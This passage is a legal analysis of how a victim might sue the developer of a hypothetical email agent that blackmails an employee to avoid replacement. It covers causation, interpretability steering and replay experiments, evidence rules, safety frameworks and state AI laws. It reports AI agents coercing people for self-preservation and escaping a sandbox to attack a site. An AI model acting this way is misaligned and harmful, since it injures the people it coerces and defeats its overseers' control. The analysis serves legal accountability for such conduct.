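Courts have faced a similar problem with drugs and toxic chemicals. In a case about the diabetes drug Onglyza, the California Court of Appeal (2023) defined general causation as a product's ability to cause a disease in anyone. Specific causation means that the product was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury. Steering experiments on the email agent could prove general causation, because they test whether the state can raise the rate of coercion, but they don't show that the state produced the threat to this employee.

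Suppose that 22 of every 100 test runs end in blackmail without the state and 30 do with it. The agent would have made 22 of those 30 threats anyway, so only 8 are due to the state. A victim who knows nothing more has a 27% chance of being one of the 8, and loses, because the law requires more than 50%. If the state raised the rate to 50, it would account for 28 of the 50 threats, or 56%, and the victim would win. With *p*₀ as the rate without the state and *p*₁ as the rate with it, the share is

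(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

which exceeds one half only if the state more than doubles the rate.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this arithmetic to California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, 43 F.3d 1311 (1995). The plaintiffs blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for children's limb defects. Such defects occur in about one birth per thousand without the drug, so the court required proof that they occur in more than two per thousand with it. Most of the plaintiffs' experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" the defects, and the plaintiffs lost. The court admitted that its rule would produce some unjust results, since a drug that raises a risk by half injures people who can never prove that it caused their injuries.

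The Third Restatement is more flexible. Under its commentary, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, evidence of a doubled risk can get a plaintiff to a jury, but requiring it is usually wrong. Other evidence, such as the dose a person received or their exposure to other causes, can raise or lower the probability of causation. For the email agent, the equivalent evidence would be how strongly the state was active, whether the user's instructions also encouraged threats, and whether the firm was using the version that the researchers had tested.

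The figure of 8 in 30 is also a minimum, because a state might prevent some threats while producing others, as some emotions appear to do in Claude. If it prevented 10 of the original 22 and produced 18 new ones, the total would still be 30, but the state would have caused 18 of them. Nobody can tell from the two rates alone whether the state caused 8 of the 30 threats or 18.

The choice of experiment matters even more, because a victim needs to compare the ordinary agent with the same agent when the state is suppressed. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a small study of Gemma 3 12B, suggests from its calm-steering result that about four fifths of the ordinary blackmail would not have happened in a calmer model. The study's runs with added desperation don't help a victim, because nobody steers a customer's agent towards desperation.

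| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Share of the higher rate due to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: state absent or present | 22% | 30% | 27% |
| Invented: state absent or present | 22% | 50% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B: ordinary or steered towards desperation | 67% | 80% | about 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B: steered towards calm or ordinary | 13% | 67% | about 81% |

The last figure would satisfy the Ninth Circuit if it were reliable, but the study was small and lacked a matching control.

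### Does the employee have to prove the state's role at all?

A victim must prove that the developer's wrong caused the harm, but the internal state need not be part of that wrong. If the developer was careless to let the agent send mail without approval, the employee has to show that an approval step would probably have stopped the threat. An expert can explain that without mentioning desperation. The employee needs to prove the state's role only if they argue that the developer should have acted on the state itself, such as by steering the agent towards calm. A sensible lawyer would therefore rely on the approval step to prove causation and use the interpretability finding mainly to prove what the developer knew.

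Even this approach can fail to meet the 50% threshold. The hypothetical $600,000 monitor stops 60% of threats, so it would probably have stopped this one. A monitor that stopped only 40% would still save the large developer's victims $800,000 a year, so leaving it out would still be careless. But no victim could prove from the 40% figure alone that the monitor would have helped them. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery in comparable medical cases, but a California appeals court refused to in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

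California does not require plaintiffs to rule out every other possible cause. In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals America* (2015), a smoker developed bladder cancer after taking the diabetes drug Actos. The trial judge excluded his expert for failing to rule out other causes, including chemicals he might have been exposed to at work. The California Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake, because the mere possibility of another cause does not defeat a claim without substantial evidence that it played a role. The court relied on an earlier case in which a diner ate raw tuna and fell ill from bacteria normally found in chicken. The jury could infer that a dirty rag had carried the bacteria across the kitchen, even though she might have picked them up elsewhere.

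If the developer's own tests show that the email agent often makes threats even with the state suppressed, the developer can do more than speculate that the threat would have happened anyway. The employee would then want evidence about this particular incident.

### Replaying the incident

Doctors sometimes take a patient off a suspect drug to see whether a reaction stops, and then give the drug again. The Restatement's commentary recognises such results as evidence of cause. A developer can run a better test, because it can return an agent to the moment before the threat as often as it likes.

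An expert would load the version of the model the firm was using, give it the same instructions and emails, and run it from there 200 times normally and 200 times with the state suppressed. If 90 of the normal runs and 30 of the suppressed runs ended in a threat, about two thirds of the threats in the normal runs depended on the state. Anthropic used much the same method on destructive coding sessions with Claude Mythos Preview.

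Storing all of an agent's internal activity would be expensive. A model with 60 layers of 8,000 numbers each, at two bytes a number, generates almost a megabyte for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so a session of 10,000 tokens would fill nearly ten gigabytes. But anyone with the exact model and the complete text, including any hidden reasoning, can recompute the activity almost perfectly. The employee's lawyer should therefore demand at once that the developer preserve both, because deleting the old version of the model may destroy the best evidence for either side.

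The experts would probably disagree about where to start the replay. If it starts after the agent has written out its plan to threaten the employee, suppressing the state may come too late. An earlier start gives the state more time to affect the outcome, but also gives the agent more chances to diverge from what happened. The Gemma study could detect the coming blackmail only at the end of the model's reasoning, so the starting point could decide the result. The expert should report results from several starting points, not just the most favourable one.

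The replay also needs controls. When the Gemma researcher removed the pattern that predicted blackmail from all 48 of the model's layers, blackmail fell to zero, but all fifteen outputs were gibberish. In an earlier test, subtracting the same pattern seemed to reduce blackmail, but a random change of equal size reduced it just as much.

Steering moves a model's activity away from the patterns it learned in training, which can harm its fluency and general abilities, according to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026). An expert should therefore also suppress several random patterns at the same strength and check that the agent can still handle ordinary mail. But random steering does not always disrupt a model. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which tested control over when models refuse requests, steering with two random directions had little or no effect on five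 of six models. If suppressing random patterns left the email agent's threats unchanged but suppressing desperation stopped them, the employee would have strong evidence, even if the desperation pattern is a proxy for the agent's situation, as Peiris suspects.

### Will the judge admit it?

*86% fake*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, explains that Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges consider whether the method has been tested, how often it errs, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how widely they accept it. In the Bendectin case, one expert was willing to say that the drug had caused each child's injuries, but the court excluded his opinion because he could not explain how medical records had let him rule out every other cause. For the same reason, a court should exclude the opinion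 of an expert who concluded from reading the agent's emails that it had been desperate.

In California's leading case, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, the California Supreme Court (2012) upheld the exclusion of an expert on lost profits. A small dental-implant company with annual profits of about $101,000 had sued the university over a clinical study. The company's expert compared it with the largest companies in the industry and said that a successful study would have led to profits of $200 million to $1 billion. The court told judges to exclude opinions that are speculative, rest on unsuitable material or do not follow from that material, but not to choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies.

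Under *Sargon*, a court might exclude an expert opinion that relies on a steering experiment on an unreleased model to explain a threat in a customer's office. A controlled replay of the incident closes most of the gap between the experiment and the threat. But *Sargon* left in place an older California rule that new scientific techniques must be generally accepted by scientists in the field. The Ninth Circuit has said that federal courts can admit methods that only a minority of scientists accept. A California state court that treats the replay as a new technique might therefore exclude evidence that a federal court would admit.

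AI-written descriptions of a model's activity, like those in Anthropic's recent system cards, raise a further problem because they can be wrong. A proposed federal Rule 707 would address machine-generated evidence. The National Law Review expects hearings under the rule to require error rates and validation studies, but does not expect the rule to be adopted before the end of 2027.

### Getting the records

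The developer holds nearly all the evidence the employee needs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which plaintiffs cannot justify access to a system without evidence that only access would provide. The paper compares two criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant access to the program's source code, partly because published descriptions explained the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access after the defence pointed to an audit of a similar program, which had revealed a hidden design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

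The employee could cite Anthropic's published findings as a specific reason to look inside a comparable system, as the New Jersey defendant did with the earlier audit. The system card's account of blackmail would help too. The employee does not need a copy of the model, because an independent expert could run the replay on the developer's own servers. Cen and colleagues suggest that courts can often substitute one kind of access for another, such as supervised testing in place of source code.

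Developers will still object that the material contains trade secrets and other people's mail. Alexander (2026) notes that courts can seal records, limit who sees them or have the judge review them privately. In The New York Times's copyright suit, a court even ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that users had deleted. The email-agent request is much narrower, since it concerns one session, one model version and a known set of tests. (European law gives claimants some additional help with disclosure.)

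Attorney-client privilege probably does not protect the memo, because researchers wrote it as part of their ordinary work. Copying in a lawyer would not change that. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Some companies have asked for a separate privilege for candid internal reviews, but a California appeals court rejected one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

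A replay that the developer's lawyers commission after the threat has more protection from disclosure, because it is work done to prepare for a lawsuit. The employee might still obtain the results by showing a real need for them, for example because the developer no longer has the model version. An employee with access to the model would usually have to run their own replay.

Federal Rule 407 excludes later repairs as proof of a defective design or inadequate warning as well as negligence, so a plaintiff in federal court may be unable to use the repair evidence that *Ault* allows in California's strict liability cases. The rule does not cover the investigation behind a repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that it did not exclude reports on tests done after an accident. A developer's study of why its agent made the threat could therefore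 be admissible even if the resulting update was not.

### The prompt, the settings and the agent's own act

The developer may accept that its agent sent the threat but blame something that happened after the release. Such an intervening act relieves a defendant of liability only if it was outside the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chased him at high speed, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because the contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving.

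A user who tells the email agent to do whatever it takes to keep the current system is being careless, but developers should expect that. The developer's defence would be much stronger if a manager had ordered the agent to blackmail the employee, because giving that order would be the manager's own crime and a replay might show that the agent obeyed whether or not the state was active.

The firm's settings are more likely to reduce what the developer pays than to excuse it. Under section 1431.2 of California's Civil Code, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, which include distress. If a jury set those damages at $200,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to the firm for ignoring a clear warning and the rest to the developer, the developer would owe $80,000. The California Supreme Court held in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992) that an employer's share of fault reduces what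 other defendants owe in non-economic damages even if workers' compensation protects the employer from suit, so the employee might never recover the other $120,000. The developer could still owe the full amount of any economic damages, subject to adjustment for workers' compensation benefits.

In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code prevents the developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That excuse seems the most natural one, since the agent may have written out its reasons and chosen the victim. A court should also reject the claim that the agent's choice was an intervening cause, because it is the same argument in different words. The developer could still use a replay as evidence on causation, to show that a proposed safeguard would have made no difference.

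Other states have no such section, but the argument is weak there too. A software agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot place the blame on it, and the developer's tests had revealed that the agent might choose to threaten someone.

### Distress without bodily injury

If the threat had led the employee to attempt suicide and suffer injuries, those injuries would be a kind of harm that negligence law commonly compensates, though the parties might dispute what caused them. Many of the chatbot suits concern deaths or physical injuries, which is one reason they fit existing law better.

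California does not always require physical injury. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and should tell her husband, and the couple's marriage broke down. The California Supreme Court allowed the husband to sue for serious emotional distress alone. Later decisions have generally limited such claims to cases in which the defendant had assumed a duty to the plaintiff or had some relationship with them. The employee harmed by the email agent has suffered a comparable intrusion into private life, but the doctor had dealt with the husband at least indirectly, and the developer had no such dealings with the employee.

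*Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993) is a greater obstacle. Firestone sent toxic waste to a landfill, and the waste contaminated the water of neighbours, who feared they would develop cancer. The court said that, without such a duty or relationship, a plaintiff can usually recover for distress only if the defendant's carelessness threatened physical injury. A threat to reveal an affair does not obviously put the victim in physical danger.

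The employee's best answer is section 47 of the Third Restatement, which allows recovery for serious distress caused by careless conduct in certain activities that are especially likely to cause it. Traditional examples include mishandling a corpse and wrongly announcing a death. The employee could argue that running an agent with access to private mail and the power to send messages is another such activity. The argument is reasonable, and the memo supports it by showing that the developer knew of this danger, but a court would have to extend the category to accept it.

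A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require physical injury, and the memo might prove recklessness. But *Potter* also requires that the reckless conduct be directed at the plaintiff or occur in the presence of a plaintiff the defendant is aware of. A developer that releases an agent to thousands of firms has probably never heard of the employee. A court would have to extend the law to attribute the agent's targeting to the developer, because the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' conduct does not cover software.

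Product liability developed to compensate injuries to people and their property, and the Third Restatement generally leaves purely emotional harm to the rules on emotional distress. An employee who proves that the agent was defective may therefore still lose if the only harm was emotional.

### Lost wages and the firm's losses

The lost job raises the rule against recovering purely economic loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a months-long leak from a storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence because they had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the gas company. The court worried that liability would have no sensible stopping point.

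The employee can reply that an agent's threat has one identifiable target, so the developer's liability would be much easier to limit. *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979) offers some support. The court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work on its premises had cost it business, although the restaurant's landlord had hired the contractor. But that work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant, whereas the developer sold the agent to help the firm, and the employee was merely someone whose mail the agent could read. An employee who proved a compensable injury could also recover wages lost because of it, so the claim for wages largely depends on the claim for distress.

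The firm may have paid for an investigation, lost a client and settled with the employee. It would most naturally sue for breach of contract, but the contract probably limits what the developer must pay. A negligence claim would usually fail because the economic loss rule stops buyers from using tort law to avoid the terms of their contracts.

Fraud is an important exception, and the memo could help the firm more than the employee in proving it. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a party to a contract can sue for fraudulent concealment if the other side broke a duty independent of the contract and exposed it to a risk of harm that the parties did not reasonably contemplate. The firm could allege that the developer knew news of a replacement triggered threats and deliberately left this out of the system card. The firm would have to prove that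 the developer intended to deceive, since a careless omission is not enough, and that the firm would have acted differently if it had known. Section 1668 of the Civil Code also prevents a developer from using a contract to excuse its own fraud.

The firm must then prove its losses. *Sargon* requires reasonable certainty that the firm would have earned the lost profits, but not mathematical precision about their amount. A firm with years of steady income from the client that left could probably meet that standard. A start-up that blamed the scandal for the loss of its first big contract would have much more trouble.

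## Do voluntary safety frameworks set the standard of care?

No federal statute defines how much care the email agent's developer owed, so the employee's lawyer would look for a standard in the developer's own promises. Large AI companies have published many such promises. A broken promise can be useful evidence, but courts do not normally treat a company's policy as the legal standard just because the company wrote it. Most of the promises also concern disasters far larger than the blackmail of one employee.

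### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses other harms through its usage policy and other work. The framework's threshold for misaligned models is a model that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. An agent that blackmails one office worker falls far below that threshold.

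Anthropic will assess how models that can automate AI research tend to behave, partly by examining their internal activity. Its plans set no rule for what to do if an assessment reveals a state that makes a model more coercive. Anthropic also publishes regular reports on its models' risks. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but most of its other claims about misalignment concern catastrophic harm.

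OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar focus and no longer includes persuasion among its tracked risks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 comes closest to covering coercion, because it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. But that threshold concerns people who misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm.

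| Framework | Harm covered | Coercion of one person | Interpretability findings | Changing the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risks | Not covered | Part of planned assessments; no rule for acting on a particular finding | The board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust; Anthropic publishes them by the date they take effect |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not covered | No rule for acting on a particular finding | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but must announce this |
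| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm, including from large-scale manipulation | Not covered | No rule for acting on a particular finding | The company expects to revise the framework as it learns more |

Competition has shaped these promises. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

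Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and still listed the July version as current on 2 December. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore have to establish which version applied when the developer released the model.

### Promises as industry custom

Under section 13 of the Third Restatement, following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. *The T.J. Hooper* is the standard example of a court finding that a custom was not careful enough. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), custom helped the plaintiff, a New York tenant who was badly cut when his shower door, made of ordinary glass, shattered. Landlords had commonly been installing safety glass for years. The state's highest court held that the jury could rely on this practice to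 find the landlord negligent, although it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard evidence it should not have. The practice did not have to be universal, as long as it was well enough defined that the landlord should have known about it.

Custom is what companies do, which may differ from what they announce, so a framework is most useful when it describes what developers already do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Major developers run and publish staged behavioural tests, so a competitor that sold an email agent without running any would have trouble defending a negligence claim. The employee could not make the same argument about probes, since developers do not customarily run them on customers' office mail.

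### Can a company's own rule be used against it?

Suppose the email agent's developer had a written rule against releasing any agent that made threats in more than 1% of staged tests, but released this one after it made threats in 5% of them. Courts disagree about how a jury may use the fact that a company broke its own rule.

In California, a jury may consider a developer's voluntary safety framework when deciding whether the developer was negligent. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the state's supreme court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what due care requires. The rules are not conclusive, because a careful employer may require more than the law does.

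Indiana courts are more cautious about using a company's own rules to set the standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section and offered the store's employee manual as evidence. The judge told jurors they could treat the manual as showing what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the jury could see the manual, but that ordinary care is an objective standard and a company may set itself a higher one. The court thought this rule would encourage companies to adopt good practices, because doing so would not make those practices legal duties.

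New York gives companies the most protection. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell against another audience member and injured her. The opera house's guidelines called for ushers to escort people to their seats when the lights were down. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and that if the rule demands more than reasonable care, breaking it is not even evidence of negligence.

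The employee would therefore prefer to sue in California. In New York, the parties would first have to argue about whether a 1% limit is stricter than reasonable care. That would be hard to settle, because nobody knows how test rates relate to threats in real offices. The developer would say it chose the limit to be extra cautious. The employee's lawyer would ask who chose 1%, what they were worried about, and who approved the release anyway.

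A company's safety rule shows that someone there foresaw a danger and thought a precaution was practicable. Both facts are relevant to negligence, even if a court does not treat the rule as law. Indiana's approach fits this reasoning best because jurors learn about the rule but must still decide what reasonable care required.

Lawyers who defend companies have noticed the risk. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) warns that plaintiffs can present a statement meant to signal good intentions as a self-imposed duty that the company failed to meet. Och advises companies to keep adopting AI policies, but to make them realistic and be able to prove they follow them.

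General statements by executives are hard to use as a standard of care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well its developer can look inside it, and on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A plaintiff could cite this to show that the company understood the value of interpretability. But the statement doesn't specify what counts as looking wrong or how long a developer should hold a model back. A rule with a 1% limit gives jurors something definite to compare with the developer's conduct.

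### Undertakings that others rely on

People who have no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there. But the Supreme Court held that once it did, and sailors relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

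Section 324A of the Second Restatement extends this idea to services that protect third parties. A defendant who performs such a service carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant took over somebody else's duty to the victim, or if someone relied on the service. The employee could argue that the developer took on testing agents for dangerous behaviour and did it badly.

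But courts read undertakings narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone compounds for Dow Corning, the implants' maker. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because the company had no reason to see its research as a service needed to protect future implant recipients. A developer that promised to test for catastrophic risks could similarly argue that it never undertook to protect office workers from blackmail.

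The employee would also have trouble using section 324A, because it covers only physical harm and the employee had probably never heard of the framework, let alone relied on it. The customer's firm might have relied on the framework, but its losses are financial. A section 324A claim would suit someone whom an agent had physically injured at a hospital that had skipped its own checks because the developer had promised to run them.

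### Promises that mislead

A safety promise can also be a false statement about a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Marc Kasky, a California resident, alleged that Nike made false statements in its public replies to reports of bad conditions in factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that the replies were part of a public debate and had full free-speech protection. The California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The case settled before a trial on whether the claims were false.

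An AI company's claim that "an outside laboratory tests every agent before release" is either true or false, but a court would probably dismiss "safety is our highest priority" as too vague to mislead anyone. A safety framework contains both kinds of claim, along with many predictions and plans. Anthropic expressly says that the goals in its safety roadmap are public goals, not "hard commitments", so missing one would not by itself make the roadmap misleading.

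Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The firm might meet that condition if it bought the agent after reading a false claim about testing. The employee would have trouble meeting it because they bought nothing. California's attorney general does not have to prove such a loss, which is partly why *California v. OpenAI* can include allegations about OpenAI's safety claims.

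### The Hawaii suit

Tamlyn Hunt has asked a federal court to enforce OpenAI's promises directly, by stopping the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopts safety measures that Hunt says it has already endorsed. Hunt, a Hawaii resident who studies philosophy and neuroscience, describes the suit in *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion article in Scientific American. The claims are defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance.

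Hunt wants OpenAI to restore a commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, and to carry out the approach in its essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Hunt also wants better governance, safeguards against election manipulation, and protection for Hawaii's cultural and natural resources. Hunt describes these as standards OpenAI has publicly endorsed. That description fits the research commitment well, but the article mentions no promise by OpenAI about Hawaii's resources.

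OpenAI's first response was that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. This goes too far as a general answer to tort claims, because judges and juries have long decided whether makers of new technology took reasonable care. But the argument is stronger against Hunt's request than it would be against the email-agent claim. Hunt is asking a judge to supervise a company's research budget before any identified person has been hurt, and federal courts require plaintiffs to have personally suffered a concrete injury or to face one imminently.

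The 20% commitment is also hard to use in a negligence case. Developers have no general custom of spending that share, and a plaintiff could rarely prove that a larger research budget would have prevented a particular injury. The 1% limit on threats in testing is easier to use. If the email agent's developer had followed it, the developer would not have released the agent in that form, so the employee could connect the broken promise to the harm. A court is much more likely to use a promise as evidence when it specifies a precaution against the danger that hurt the plaintiff.

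### The White House accord

The broadest promise so far has no such detail, but it covers more kinds of behaviour than the companies' own frameworks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

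- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the people doing it.

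The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The softest commitment is on the board committee, because the companies only "will aim" to hold a meeting of it by that date, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

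President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A court would almost certainly not treat it as a contract that the employee could sue on, but it would more plausibly serve as evidence of custom. Six of the largest AI companies have agreed that frontier developers should have outside auditors, so a company that still had none in mid-2027 would find it hard to argue that auditing was an eccentric idea. The evidence would be much stronger once the companies had hired auditors and used them for a while.

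The word "alignment" could matter most to the employee, because the accord does not limit it to catastrophic risks. An agent that blackmails staff to avoid replacement is badly aligned by almost any definition. If a signatory's researchers wrote a memo like the one in the email agent case, the employee could argue that they had identified the kind of problem the signatory promised to fix. The developer would answer that the accord is two pages long and names cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as its main examples. Neither reading is certain, but the employee has a better argument here than under Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework.

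The accord will also create records, which may be more useful to a plaintiff than the promise that led to them. For example, an auditor might report that nobody had followed up on the blackmail findings, and the board committee might receive that report before the release. The developer could then hardly claim that the memo never reached senior people.

Politicians and companies disagree about how much the accord settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to the president, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text does not rule out later laws.

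An earlier voluntary framework, which the government and leading AI companies agreed on in August for official reviews of frontier models, would be harder to use in court. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the public could not yet see it. Customers cannot rely on a document they have never seen, and a smaller developer can say it had no way of knowing what the document recommended.

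### Where a promise has become law

California has made some of these promises binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic handles these duties in documents separate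 from its voluntary policy, so breaking the policy does not automatically break the law. (The European Union's code of practice ties voluntary commitments to legal duties in a different way.)

The email agent's blackmail of one employee falls far below the harm threshold in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does what would be extortion if a person did it, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

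The reporting rules are also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and much less if someone is in imminent danger. These reports do not go to the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. That exclusion is part of a further category in the Act, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and applies when the developer designed the test to elicit such deception. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but would still have to show that the incident revealed a materially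 higher catastrophic risk.

The developer might have to report the incident as a loss of control that caused bodily injury if the email agent's threat led the employee to attempt suicide and suffer injuries, but it would not have to if the employee suffered only distress and lost wages.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

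Neither Act gives the victim of an AI system a new right to sue or takes away the right to bring an ordinary tort claim. A violation could still help a plaintiff. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. A person hurt in a large AI-enabled cyberattack might benefit from this presumption. The email agent's victim probably would not, because the legislature wrote SB 53 to address catastrophes.

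Complying with either Act would not protect the developer from the employee's claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts ordinarily treat compliance with regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not as a safe harbour. Here it would be weak evidence, because a developer can follow every rule about catastrophic risk and still do nothing about blackmail.

### Liability shields and federal preemption

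Some legislators want to make compliance a defence. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, disclose the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, and document known failures. It would also have to update these documents soon after discovering a new failure, and it would have no protection if it acted recklessly. The bill would not cover most uses of the email agent, but it shows how a developer could lose immunity by hiding an interpretability discovery.

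California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would originally have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage if a private body approved by the state had certified their systems.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional shields like these reduce a company's reason to do more than the conditions require. Without its hypothetical $600,000 monitor, the large developer would owe up to $1.2 million a year for threats the monitor would have stopped, if every victim could prove a compensable injury and win. Installing the monitor would then save the developer money. But if a statute gave it immunity for publishing a system card and running a fixed set of tests, it would owe nothing with or without the monitor, and installing one would only cost it $600,000. The shield might still be worth having if the required tests were good and legislators updated them often,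 but methods for finding internal states have changed a great deal within a single year.

Congress could also displace state law altogether. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises a White House proposal to preempt state AI laws. Congress has not enacted it. Duball reports that Congress is deadlocked and that Trump opposes federal legislation on developers' safety duties. An executive order alone cannot abolish state tort law.

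If Congress does act, the employee's claim could depend on how the statute is worded. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient was injured when a heart catheter burst. The Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring additional state "requirements" for such devices also barred most of his tort claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the statute barred any conflicting state "law or regulation" but preserved liability under common law. The Court let a man sue over the lack of a propeller guard after his wife fell from a boat and died when the propeller struck her. A federal statute that preempted only state AI "laws" might therefore displace SB 53 and RAISE while leaving ordinary negligence in place, especially if Congress included a clause preserving tort claims.

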